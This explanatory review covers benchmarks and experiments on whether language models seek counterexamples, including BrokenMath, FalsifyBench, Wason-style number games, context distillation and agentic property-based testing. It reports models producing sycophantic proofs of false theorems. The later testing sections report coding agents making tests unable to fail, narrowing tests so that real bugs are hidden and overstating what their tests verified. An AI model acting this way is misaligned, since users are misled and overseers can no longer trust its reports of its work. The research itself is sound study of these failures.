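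### Counterexamples from textbooks

A program can check the voting example or a REFUTE input, but it can't check most mathematics written in ordinary prose. For *One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known! Counterexample-Driven Conceptual Reasoning in Mathematical LLMs*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,216 statements from university textbooks on counterexamples. In their benchmark, CounterMath, a model must judge whether each statement is true and explain why. Most of the statements are true, so the score gives equal weight to the true and false ones. OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest, with 60.1 out of 100.

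The study also tested whether models reason from examples. GPT-4o picked out the examples in each answer and judged whether they matched the textbook's. Qwen2.5-Math-72B gave examples in 76.6% of its answers, but its score for examples fully consistent with the textbook's was only 38.9%. People who reviewed 100 cases agreed with GPT-4o's judgement of the match 93.5% of the time.

That agreement doesn't make the score a measure of valid counterexamples. For example, a textbook might use |x|, which has a corner at 0, to refute the claim that every continuous function is differentiable everywhere. A model could instead offer |x − 3| or a continuous function with no derivative at any point. Both are valid, but a judge looking for resemblance to |x| might accept the first and reject the second. It might also accept a faulty example that looks like the textbook's. For practitioners, CounterMath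 is more useful as a source of statements than as a way of scoring examples.

### Which tests a model chooses

Bertolazzi and colleagues built FalsifyBench, a game that adapts Wason's experiment for language models. It uses categories of things instead of rules about numbers, partly because the models' training data very likely includes the 2-4-6 puzzle. The categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, so that "vertebrate" comes under "animal".

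The player might start with three items such as a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsius glis. All three are vertebrates, but the hidden category is "animal". On each turn, the player states its current guess and proposes three more items, and a second copy of the same model says whether they fit the hidden category. If the guess is "vertebrates", proposing three kinds of fish is a positive test and will only confirm the guess. Proposing three kinds of insect is a negative test and would show that the category is broader. The player can announce an answer at any point and has 20 turns to get it right.

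Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat found the category in 75% of its games and GPT-OSS-120B in 68%. The best model without reasoning training, DeepSeek-V3.1, found it in 41%, and the others without such training in 33% to 35%. Reasoning training alone was not enough, since the small reasoning models GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in only 12% and 21% of games.

Models that used a larger share of positive tests tended to do worse. Positive tests made up 27.3% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning training. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the share of positive tests and the success rate was −0.78, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites.

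Bertolazzi and colleagues designed the games to favour negative tests. The opening items always come from a narrower category than the hidden one, so the player's first guess is usually too narrow, as it was in Wason's task. A model could therefore score well by making negative tests automatically, without being able to tell which test suits a situation.

The link is also correlational. The models that made more negative tests may have succeeded because they were better at thinking of categories. Bertolazzi and colleagues partly addressed this by analysing all 1,200 games together and adjusting for each model's general level. Each rise of ten percentage points in the share of positive tests was associated with odds of success about a third lower. But a player that has run out of ideas may fall back on positive tests, so they could be a result of failing rather than a cause. The experiment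 by Jhaveri and colleagues is better evidence of a cause, because they changed how the models tested and success rose.

The quality of the feedback seems to have mattered less. A human annotator checked a sample of the models' answers in the second role and found that most models were right between 85% and 95% of the time. GLM-5 and GPT-5-Nano were about equally reliable in that role, yet GLM-5 won 58% of its games and GPT-5-Nano won 12%.

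#### Turn by turn

Counting negative tests shows what the player was trying to do, but a negative test can fail to refute a wrong guess, as 6-4-2 does in Wason's task. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore had GPT-5-Mini label how each guess related to the hidden category, and worked out which tests had refuted the guess. For almost every model, the guess was too narrow on more than half of the turns.

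Tests refuted the current guess 59.2% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B, 49.5% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 18.0% for Llama-4-Maverick. The rank correlation between this rate and the share of positive tests was −0.94, so in these games counting positive tests is a good substitute for the more laborious count of refutations. The two most successful models refuted their guesses less often than GPT-OSS-20B did; refuting a guess helps only if the player can then think of a better one.

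The lost games support this. In those games, guesses more often overlapped with the hidden category without containing it or being contained in it. For GPT-5.2-Chat, the share of such turns was 27 percentage points higher than in the games it won. Players also started to guess rules about spelling, such as that every item begins with the letter "a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one guess of this kind in 92% of its lost games. That figure should be discounted somewhat, because a lost game always runs to the 20-turn limit and so gives the player more chances to make such a guess.

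### What models do after their first answer

In FalsifyBench, the model's task is to test guesses. A model's written reasoning on ordinary problems is better evidence of habit, because nobody has told it to test anything. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined how eight reasoning models behaved after they reached an answer to a mathematics problem. The study collected 3,427 reasoning traces from each model, on problems from five benchmarks.

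Their method treats each line of a trace as a step. A second language model reads the trace and marks every line that reaches a candidate answer. It only needs to recognise when the trace has produced the quantity the question asks for, not solve the problem itself. Suppose a trace reaches 42, rechecks the algebra and gets 42 again, then tries another method and gets 45. It contains three candidate answers, and the two stretches between them are called "reflections". People checked 426 candidate answers from 100 traces and accepted 94% of them. Changing the second model or its prompt made little difference to where the first candidate answer appeared.

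An automatic checker then marks each candidate as right or wrong, which gives five types of reflection:

| Before the reflection | After it | Kang and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | Corrective |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | None |
| Right | Wrong | None |

More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models under 2% were corrective. Text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the total, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where they had more mistakes to find.

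It seems unfair to count the first row of the table against a model. A careful reasoner would check right answers too, since it doesn't know in advance which ones they are, and these checks lower the correction rate because they have nothing to correct. The hand-checked traces had a little over four candidate answers each, so about three reflections, or about 300 reflections per 100 traces. If 80 of the 100 first answers were right, a model that fixed all 20 wrong ones at the first opportunity would still have a correction rate of only about 7% (20 of 300). A rate of 2% would mean six corrections, or 30% of the mistakes, which is poor but much better than "2%" suggests.

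A practitioner should therefore separate the traces by whether the first answer was right, then measure the share of wrong first answers that the model corrects and the share of right first answers that it replaces with wrong ones. The practitioner should also record how much computation the model uses to re-check right answers.

Even those numbers don't measure how hard the model tried to find a mistake. A check counts as confirmatory if the answer stays the same, whether the model substituted the answer back into the original equation, which could expose an error, or restated its last three lines, which probably couldn't. The method also misses any checking before the first answer, including attempts to disprove a lemma. Someone would have to read a sample of traces to find out how often a model looks for a case that would prove it wrong.

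Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on traces cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total amount of text the same. The versions trained on the longest traces did 4.05 percentage points better on average. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this, and later correction for only 0.3. The training traces all ended in the right answer and had reached it more than six times before cutting, so they contained many examples of confirming a right answer and probably few of abandoning a wrong one.

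### False theorems without warning

A more direct way to test for the habit is to ask a model to prove something false. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had GPT-5-Mini use the official solutions to turn them into false but plausible statements. A former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then revised the statements and discarded any that were meaningless or too obvious, which left 504.

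One of the original problems is to find all functions f, from the integers of at least 10¹⁰⁰ to the integers, that satisfy f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y) for a fixed positive integer c. In the altered version, the model must show that some such function is not zero everywhere. But the zero function is the only solution. A model can discover this by trying to solve the original problem, but it can also confidently write a page of algebra that ends in a function that doesn't work.

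Petrov and colleagues sorted the responses into four kinds. The best kind identifies the statement as false, disproves it and recovers the original theorem. The second detects the flaw without recovering the theorem, and the third proves the original theorem without disproving the false statement. The fourth, which they call sycophantic, offers a proof of the false statement. They labeled each response by a vote among three calls to GPT-5-Mini, and these labels agreed with human labels 95% of the time on 250 responses.

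GPT-5 did best but still offered proofs of 29.0% of the false statements, compared with 37.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Models that solved more of the original problems tended to accept fewer false statements. However, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the worst record on the false statements even though it solved 48.4% of the originals, the third-best result of the ten models.

A model might accept a false theorem because it never looked for a flaw, or because it looked and couldn't find one. Petrov and colleagues' data partly separate these explanations. On the proof problems, GPT-5 "proved" 47.7% of the false versions of problems it had failed to solve in their original form, and 21.5% of the false versions of problems it had solved. In the second group it evidently had most of the mathematics it needed, so lack of skill is a less likely explanation. It remains possible, since solving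 the original once doesn't guarantee solving it again, and a small language model judged which proofs were correct.

BrokenMath also tests what happens when the false claim appears to be the model's own. A user asks the model to invent a theorem, the experimenters replace its reply with a false statement from the benchmark, and the user then asks for a proof. Models accepted false statements up to 15.6 percentage points more often in this setting. This result fits the blind spot for their own errors that Tsui measured, and the setting is closer to that of a model building on its own conjectures.

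Petrov and colleagues tested whether stated confidence could be used to reduce how often models accept false statements and offer proofs of them. They sampled 16 responses per problem from two Qwen models and kept the one with the lowest stated confidence, since a model might be less confident when it has detected a mistake. This reduced acceptance by 6.4 points for the larger model, and no other selection rule they tried helped much.

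Disproving a BrokenMath statement often doesn't involve a counterexample in the sense used so far. The altered function problem claims that something exists, so disproving it requires a proof that no such thing exists. Petrov and colleagues report that one of their three most common alterations is to ask for a counterexample when there is none. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model questions what it is told to prove, and a model could do well without being good at constructing witnesses.

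Competition results have improved quickly since then. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad, but that models still frequently claim to prove false statements. The paper introduces BrokenArXiv, a harder test of the same kind, with 87 false statements based on recent research papers.

### Problems that have no answer

Petrov and colleagues had to invent their false statements, and invented flaws may have a recognisable style. In *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) used flaws that occurred naturally. They had paid mathematicians to write difficult problems for a benchmark, and had rejected some because they contradicted themselves, left out an assumption or had no unique answer. They made a test from 99 of the rejected problems. A model gets credit only if it identifies the problem as unanswerable and addresses what is wrong with the mathematics.

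The open-weight model GLM-5 had the highest average score over three attempts, 49.49%. GPT-5 averaged 43.09%, Claude Opus 4.5 26.60% and Qwen3-235B 2.69%. With 99 problems, the gap between GLM-5 and GPT-5 could easily be due to chance, but their lead over Qwen3-235B could not.

GLM-5 identified the flaw in at least one of three attempts on 73.74% of the problems, far above its average of 49.49%. On many problems it could identify the flaw but didn't do so reliably. This suggests a weak habit more than a missing skill, although a model that called problems flawed at random would also score higher with three tries.

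More computation didn't consistently help. When Son and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort and then its text limit, the share of hard but valid problems it solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 18.53% to 26.47% and then 29.71%. By the same measure, its score on the flawed problems fell from 60.61% to 52.53%, then rose to 55.56%. The model seems to have used the extra reasoning to look for an answer, even when a problem had none.

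### Measuring one model

Published scores go out of date within months, so a practitioner will usually have to run tests like these on the model in question. Each of them answers a fairly narrow question:

| Test | What a good result shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| REFUTE, CodeHacker | The model can break a program it knows to be faulty | Whether it would suspect the program unasked, or report faults in a working one |
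| CounterMath | The model can judge textbook statements and illustrate them as the book does | Whether its own examples are valid |
| FalsifyBench | The model chooses tests that expose guesses that are too narrow | Whether it would test a claim unasked, or choose well when its guess is too broad |
| Candidate answers in traces | Further reasoning fixes wrong answers | How seriously the model examined the answers it kept |
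| BrokenMath | The model notices that a theorem it has to prove is false | Whether a failure comes from missing skill or missing habit |
| Flawed problems from Soohak | The model notices and explains flaws unprompted | How often it finds fault with sound problems |

To separate skill from habit, a practitioner can give the model the same false statements twice, once with a plain request for a proof and once with an instruction to check first whether the statement is true. When Petrov and colleagues added such an instruction, DeepSeek-V3.1's acceptance of false statements fell from 70.2% to about 36%. The model avoided about 64% of the false proofs when told to check but only 30% otherwise, so by default it used its skill in less than half of the cases where it could have. The false statements it still accepted may require training in the skill itself. Most of the improvement came from responses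 that proved the correct theorem without pointing out the user's mistake, so a practitioner who wants the model to flag mistakes should count those responses separately.

The practitioner should also run the same two prompts on true statements. An instruction to check may just make a model more likely to call any statement false, which would look like skill on a test where every statement is false. BrokenMath includes the original problems, but its score for them records only whether the model solved them, so it doesn't distinguish wrongly rejecting a true statement from failing to prove it. If half the statements are true, a model that rejects everything gets those wrong. When a program can check a counterexample to a false statement, the practitioner can give credit only for a valid counterexample, which a model is unlikely to guess.

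## Instructing a model to seek disconfirming tests, and training it to do so unprompted

Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check a statement before proving it roughly halved the number of false theorems it accepted, but this works only if someone remembers to include the instruction. Developers can instead try to train a model to behave as though the instruction were always there. Jhaveri and colleagues tried both approaches with a version of Wason's number game. They measured how language models test their guesses, told the models to test them differently, and then trained two of the models to do so without the instruction.

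### The game and the ratio

The model sees three whole numbers that fit a hidden rule. In each of 45 rounds, it states its best guess at the rule and proposes three numbers of its own, and a program reports whether those numbers fit the rule. The model is never told whether a guess is right, whereas Wason told his students when they had announced a wrong rule. A game counts as a success if any of the guesses matches the hidden rule. Another language model judges whether a guess matches, and it agreed with a human in 198 of 200 cases.

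The rules come in groups of four that all fit the same opening numbers. For example, −9, 55 and −71 are all odd, the middle one is the largest, they have mixed signs, and at least one is a multiple of 3. Each of these is the hidden rule in a separate game, so a model can't tell from the opening numbers which one is right. There are four groups, each with five opening triples, so every model played 80 games. The study tested eight models but counts them as eleven, because three sizes of Qwen3 played both with and without a "thinking mode" in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

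Like Wason, Jhaveri and colleagues divided the number of tests incompatible with the current guess (negative tests) by the number compatible with it (positive tests). Suppose the hidden rule is "all odd" and the model guesses that the middle number must be the largest. It tries 1, 7, 3 and then 3, 9, 5, which both fit the guess and get a yes. Then it tries 9, 5, 1, which doesn't fit the guess but also gets a yes, so the guess is wrong. If the model now guesses "all odd", the count stops at one incompatible test and two compatible ones, a ratio of 0.5.

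The researchers calculate a model's overall ratio by adding up the tests from all its games before dividing. Suppose a model makes 1 incompatible and 2 compatible tests in its first game, then 5 incompatible and 40 compatible tests in a second game that it never solves. Its ratio for both games is 6/42, or 0.14. A lost game contributes all 45 tests and a quickly solved one only a few, so the ratio mostly reflects the games the model lost.

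It also gives every negative test equal credit, whether or not that test could have refuted the guess. Bertolazzi and colleagues criticise the study for not tracking how each guess relates to the hidden rule. The relation matters because some of the rules are narrow, such as "all end in 1", and only a compatible test can refute a guess that is broader than the rule, such as "all odd".

### Two instructions from psychology

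Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed both of their instructions from experiments on people. They adapted Think-in-Opposites from *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (Branchini, Burro and Bianchi, 2023). The player picks one property of the example and tests a triple with the opposite property. Someone who notices that 2-4-6 is increasing would try 6-4-2. A yes suggests that the property is irrelevant, and a no suggests that it may matter.

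In *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task*, Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025) later checked whether the opposites themselves were what helped, dividing 180 people into three equal groups. Of those who tested opposites, 78% found the rule, compared with 37% of those with no training and 38% of those who listed the properties of 2-4-6 and built tests from them without looking for opposites. The opposites group proposed fewer triples before each announcement than the untrained group, but was more likely to try a descending one.

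An opposite triple can still fit the current guess. In the example above, a model that guesses "the middle number is the largest" might notice that the opening numbers are odd and try 2, 8, 4. This triple fits the guess, so it counts as compatible, but the answer is no, which refutes the guess. Think-in-Opposites can therefore improve a model's tests without raising its ratio.

Dual-Goal uses the DAX and MED labels from Tweney's experiment. In each round the model states one rule for DAX triples and another for MED triples, and the program answers "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no. *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2–4–6 task* (Gale and Ball, 2006) reports that about 20% of people succeed in the standard game and over 60% in this version. In a later experiment by the same two psychologists, the choice of MED example made a large difference, with about 75% of people succeeding when they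 saw 6-4-2 but only about 20% when they saw 4-4-4. The language models saw an example of DAX and none of MED.

### What the instructions changed

The table gives the share of games each model solved, with its ratio in brackets.

| Model | Thinking | No added instruction | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 6% (0.35) | 6% (0.30) | 8% (0.57) |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 23% (0.72) | 29% (0.90) | 13% (0.41) |
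| Qwen3-32B | No | 33% (0.50) | 36% (0.63) | 10% (0.46) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 21% (0.37) | 38% (0.50) | 20% (0.53) |
| GPT-4o | No | 11% (0.25) | 16% (0.17) | 14% (0.34) |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 21% (0.15) | 36% (0.35) | 40% (0.55) |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 34% (0.19) | 48% (0.26) | 58% (0.40) |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) | 60% (0.77) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | Yes | 35% (0.32) | 46% (0.48) | 50% (0.61) |
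| QwQ-32B | Yes | 50% (0.36) | 59% (0.37) | 58% (0.81) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 73% (0.66) | 78% (0.75) | 78% (0.77) |

Jhaveri and colleagues report an average gain from 42% to 56%, which matches the average for the six thinking models over the two instructions. Across all eleven rows, the average rises from about 32% to 39%.

Without thinking mode, Think-in-Opposites raised success by about six percentage points on average, while Dual-Goal lowered it by about six. The worst case was Qwen3-32B, whose success rate fell from 33% to 10% under Dual-Goal. With no added instruction, it solved 26 of its 80 games, 18 of them with its opening guess. Under Dual-Goal it solved eight, all with its opening guess, so testing never led it to the correct rule. Badly chosen tests can't explain the drop in correct opening guesses, because the model made those guesses before running any tests. Perhaps the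 guesses got worse because the model had to state two rules at once with no room to work them out.

Switching on thinking mode raised the success rates of all three Qwen3 models but lowered their ratios. For Qwen3-32B, success rose from 33% to 41% and the ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The extra reasoning didn't make the models more likely to test against their own guesses. This seems to conflict with FalsifyBench, where the stronger reasoning models ran more negative tests, but that benchmark mostly compared different models, not one model in two modes.

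Thinking also takes many more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Qwen3-32B wrote about 7 tokens per turn without thinking and 1,030 with it. Across the five thinking models with published counts, the instructions raised the average from about 1,200 tokens per turn to 1,410 with Think-in-Opposites and 1,660 with Dual-Goal. The true totals may be higher, because thinking models broke the required format on 36% to 47% of turns and had to answer again.

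But the extra computation doesn't explain the gains. QwQ-32B solved more games with Think-in-Opposites while writing 17% fewer tokens per turn, and Qwen3-14B went from 34% to 58% under Dual-Goal with almost no change in length.

Which instruction worked better depended on the type of rule. On rules about sign, such as "all negative", the thinking models averaged 14% with no added instruction, 26% with Think-in-Opposites and 72% with Dual-Goal. On rules about number properties, such as "all prime", they averaged 65%, 71% and 57% respectively. This may be because several of the number-property rules are narrow, which makes positive tests more useful. But there were only three sign rules and five number-property rules, so the pattern could have other causes.

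Making more negative tests does not always raise a model's success rate. In a side experiment, the researchers gave three Qwen3 models a list of the rules that fitted the opening triple and allowed them only four tests. Think-in-Opposites raised Qwen3-14B's ratio from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success rate stayed at 79%. Jhaveri and colleagues suspect that this version was too easy for the choice of tests to make much difference.

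### Training the instruction into the model

A developer could leave an instruction like this in every prompt, but a standing prompt uses up part of the limited text a model can read at once and takes computation to process every time, as *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) pointed out. That paper proposed context distillation, which trains a model to respond without the prompt as it would with it. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), the "teacher" and "student" start as the same model and differ only in the text they are given.

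Jhaveri and colleagues had a teacher model play the number game with the Think-in-Opposites instruction. Each time it proposed a test, they saved the game so far, its reasoning and the three numbers it chose. They then replaced the instruction at the start of each saved game with the ordinary rules, and fine-tuned a student model to produce the same reasoning and numbers. The student's prompt doesn't include the instruction, so it can match the teacher only by learning to test that way by default.

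The teacher played 1,600 games of 45 tests each, which gave 72,000 examples. The researchers left out the turns where it announced a guess, because they wanted to teach the choice of tests. They kept the games it lost and the tests it ran after finding the right rule. They trained only Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, both in thinking mode, and tested them on 16 new rules.

| Student | Who wrote the training examples | Games solved | Ratio |
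|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No training | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, with Think-in-Opposites | 35% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, with no added instruction | 44% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, with Think-in-Opposites | 59% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | No training | 41% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | Itself, with Think-in-Opposites | 64% | 0.33 |

After learning from their own instructed play, both models did about as well without the instruction as they had with it in the prompt (36% and 61%). The 8B model's gain just missed statistical significance. The training did little damage to performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where no trained model scored more than two percentage points below its original version.

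In the third row of the table, Qwen3-8B more than doubled its success by imitating a larger model that had received no advice about opposites and had a ratio of only 0.14. Much of what a student learns from these examples must therefore be something other than disconfirmation. It may learn what kinds of rules to expect, since the reasoning in the examples discusses possible rules, and the test rules ("all odd", "all end with 1", "descending") closely resemble the training rules ("all even", "all end with 6", "ascending"). The study didn't train a model on its own play without the instruction, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from practice alone. The best evidence that the instruction added something is that the 8B student did better when its larger teacher had the instruction (59%) than when it didn't (44%).

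Newer methods might transfer the habit more fully. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) distinguishes "off-policy" distillation, in which the teacher writes the examples, from "on-policy" distillation, in which the student does. Jhaveri and colleagues used the off-policy kind, so their students learned to continue games that a well-instructed player had begun. A student playing alone has to continue from its own earlier tests, which may be worse. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student answers without the prompt, and a teacher that has the prompt then assigns a probability to each piece of that answer. Training makes a piece more likely if the teacher's probability is higher than the student's, and less likely if it is lower.

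### The Blicket task

The Blicket task comes from research on how children learn about cause and effect. Some of the objects in a room are "blickets", which can switch on a machine when placed on it. One blicket is enough under an OR rule, while an AND rule requires all of them together. The player tries combinations of objects to work out which are blickets and which rule applies. Suppose the machine lights up with objects 0 and 1 on it, and the player guesses that it needs both. Adding object 2 to the pair is a compatible test. Trying object 0 alone is an incompatible test, and the guess is wrong if the machine lights up.

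*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a text game and found that language models did worse with AND rules than with OR rules. A program that always made the most informative test solved both kinds perfectly. With AND rules, the models did better when they received that program's results in place of their own, so part of their problem was that they chose tests poorly. Stronger models have since done better. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 identified the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 AND games, while 34 of 51 adults did so. Its successful games took 10.4 tests on average, compared with 8.5 for the six best people.

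Jhaveri and colleagues used 192 games with four or eight objects and added a third rule, under which exactly one blicket must be on the machine. They rewrote Think-in-Opposites for the new task. The rewritten version helped the thinking models on average, but unevenly. Qwen3-32B rose from 57% to 86%, while QwQ-32B rose only from 80% to 82%. Models without a thinking mode gained almost nothing.

The models trained on the number game then played without the instruction. Qwen3-32B solved 77% of the games, up from 57%, so training on numbers gave it about two thirds of the benefit of an instruction written for this task. Qwen3-8B went from 32% to 34%, which could easily be chance. The 8B student trained on the larger model's instructed play had almost tripled its success in the number game, but it reached only 38% on this task, which was not a significant gain either. The small model seems to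 have learned mainly how to play the number game, while the larger one learned something more general.

Giving the trained 32B model the instruction again raised the figure from 77% to 85%, so training had evidently not captured the instruction's full effect. By contrast, *When Context Returns* (2026) found that restoring the original prompt after on-policy distillation lowered accuracy in 8 of 14 set-ups.

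### Retrying failed mathematics problems

The evidence that the habit carries over to mathematics is weaker. Jhaveri and colleagues gave the original and trained models problems from the AIME 2025 competition and from a harder set called Beyond AIME. Whenever a model answered incorrectly, they told it so and asked it to review its working and try again, up to five times. They counted a problem as solved if any of the six attempts was correct.

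| Model | AIME 2025, original | AIME 2025, trained | Beyond AIME, original | Beyond AIME, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73% | 80% | 52% | 54% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and the 8B model went from solving 10 to solving 18. The reported p-value, 0.0386, corresponds to ten problems that only the trained model solved and two that only the original solved. On Beyond AIME the p-value was 0.0414. Neither p-value would stay below 0.05 if all four comparisons here were corrected together, using the method the researchers applied to their results on instructions. The 32B model's gains were not significant even without a correction. Oddly, the mathematics gain is clearer in the 8B model, which showed no clear transfer to the Blicket task, than in the 32B model, which did.

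Scoring a model on the best of six attempts also rewards variety. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in six. Training on the number game could therefore raise Qwen3-8B's score by making it less likely to repeat the same approach, even if it were no better at finding its mistakes. The added variety would still be useful to someone who can check the answers, and Jhaveri and colleagues present the experiment as a test of whether models can abandon a failed approach.

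The researchers told the model each time that its answer was wrong, so this experiment doesn't test whether a model looks for mistakes unprompted. A test of that would let the model decide whether to reconsider. It would also have to count right answers that the model abandons. The number game ignores these, so a model that finds the rule in round 6 and rejects it in round 7 still gets full credit.

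## Giving a model a counterexample finder as a tool

In the number game, a model could test one triple per round. A model that can run Hypothesis can state a rule and check it on hundreds of generated inputs within seconds. But it has to decide which rule to state and which inputs to generate, and programmers at Jane Street had trouble with both.

Early language models were not much help. Vikram and Sunshine (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, found that GPT-4 wrote correct tests for only 21% of the properties that could be extracted from Python library documentation. In that study, GPT-4 could not run its tests and revise them, but a coding agent can. A coding agent is a language model that can run commands and edit files, and it receives the result of each action before choosing the next. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based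 Testing*, turned Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, into a bug finder with a long prompt. The agent reads the code, proposes a property, writes a generator and a test, runs the test, examines any failure, and writes a report if it still classifies the failure as a bug.

### Choosing a property

In one run, the agent examined a function in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. The agent read the function's documentation and existing tests. Numbers drawn from a Wald distribution are positive by definition, so the agent tested whether the function ever returned a negative one.

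The prompt allowed only properties stated in the code's documentation or comments, or implied by how other code uses it. The Wald property clearly meets that standard. But an agent can also infer a property that the developers never intended. The requests library, which Python programs use to fetch web pages, contains a class called LookupDict, built on Python's standard dictionary type. The agent inferred from the class's name and parent type that a LookupDict should behave like a dictionary. It doesn't, so the test failed and the agent reported a bug. Someone had raised the same complaint in 2022, and the maintainer had replied that the class was never meant to work that way. Further testing would not have exposed this false refutation, because the program did violate the property the agent had inferred.

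An agent that relies too heavily on the code can miss errors, because a test derived from a program will pass if the program applies a wrong rule consistently. In *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) therefore had an agent write down properties from a product's requirements before it opened the code. One product was a chat application in which members with the right permission could remove anyone who did not outrank them. The program implemented this rule in two places. The code that removes members allowed removal between equals, as the requirements said, but the code that shows the "kick" button did not. An agent that had seen only the code found by testing that the two disagreed, but it proposed changing the removal code, which was correct.

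Shukla and colleagues compared the two approaches on 25 applications that coding agents had built. A language-model reviewer counted 169 distinct bugs. Both approaches found 70 of them, the requirements-first agent alone found another 56, and the code-only agent alone found the remaining 43. The researchers checked 25 of these by hand and agreed that all were real. The code-only agent was better at finding malformed inputs that crash the program, which requirements seldom mention, so it seems worth using both sources.

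A property can also be too weak. A test that checks only whether a sorting function returns a list will pass for almost any faulty version. The passing result doesn't reveal this weakness, so Maaz and colleagues prompt the agent to re-examine passing tests as well as failing ones. A more reliable check is to plant a bug and see whether the test catches it, as some Jane Street developers did.

### Aiming the generator

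The agent tested the Wald function with means between 100 million and a million billion. Hypothesis soon found a failure and shrank it to a mean of exactly 100 million. According to the agent's report, the negative numbers appear at means around that size and above, so a generator limited to everyday values would probably have missed them.

Jing and colleagues examined samples of failed attempts on PBT-Bench to see why models miss bugs. In 31% of the failures with property-based tests, the generator's range didn't include the values that trigger the bug. In another 31%, the model had misused "assume", a Hypothesis command that discards inputs that don't meet a condition. The command has sensible uses, such as discarding zero when testing division, but these models had discarded exactly the inputs on which the program failed. In both cases the test passes, which wrongly suggests that the program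 is correct.

Some of this results from avoiding false alarms. Maaz and colleagues told their agent to leave out some valid inputs rather than include invalid ones if it couldn't generate exactly the valid set. For example, a database test that discards every query the server rejects never raises a false alarm over an invalid query, but it also can't detect a server that wrongly rejects valid ones.

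Developers can have agents improve their generators automatically, using measurements such as how varied the inputs are or how much of the program they execute. Keles (2026), in *Ephyra*, describes a testing library built for this purpose and reports that agents sometimes raised the measurement without making the tests better at finding bugs, which Keles regards as an open problem.

### Judging a failure

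When a test fails, the agent has to work out whether the program or the test is at fault, which programmers call triage. Maaz and colleagues prompt the agent to check whether the failure happens every time, whether a real user could supply the input, whether the property is claimed in the code, and whether anyone would be affected. If the agent decides the failure is a false alarm, it narrows the test and runs it again.

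This step can hide real bugs. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent testing a PyTorch function that rearranges an array's dimensions. The agent reported that the function failed when there were no dimensions to rearrange, but its final test no longer generated that case. Anyone who saw only that test would have concluded that the function worked. Naziri and colleagues recommend that agents record every input they exclude.

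An agent can also make a test unable to fail. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, a later account of the project by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes a test that passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught every error. The agent noticed this, removed the wrapping and found a bug.

It did not always notice. One of its published reports concerns a function that calculates the date of Easter. The test printed there catches and ignores every error, including its own failed checks, so it could never have found a bug. A separate script in the report does show the supposed bug. With the Julian calendar selected, the function gives Easter 2480 as 19 April, which is a Friday according to Python. The maintainers replied that this was intended. Python works out weekdays with the modern Gregorian calendar, and in 2480, 19 April in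 the Julian calendar is 5 May in the Gregorian one, which is a Sunday.

Most failures reported without careful triage are false alarms. Naziri and colleagues ran an agent's finished tests for longer, sampled 30 distinct failures and found that nine were real. Triage is also expensive. Keles had agents test five large programs. They found 80 verified bugs for $330, of which $195 went on triage, $67 on setup and $68 on writing reports.

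### Reporting, and what silence means

The final report on the Wald function contained the failing test, the shrunken input, a short script that reproduced the bug, and a suggested repair. The bug was real, but the agent's repair was wrong because it only replaced negative results with zero, which would have satisfied its own test. Maaz and colleagues traced the bug to a subtraction of two nearly equal numbers, which leaves mostly rounding error. Positive results were therefore inaccurate too, but the property the agent tested was too weak to detect this. NumPy's maintainers accepted a new formula with a relative error almost ten orders of magnitude smaller.

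If no test fails, the agent reports that it found no bugs, and a reader may take this as proof that the program works. In an example from *SCATE* (2026), Google's Gemini CLI agent announced that its tests for a Java program were "generated and verified", although they had exercised only 31% of the program's branches, the points where it can go one way or another. An agent that reports "no counterexample found" should therefore also report which property it tested, what inputs it generated and how many it discarded.

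### 984 reports on 100 packages

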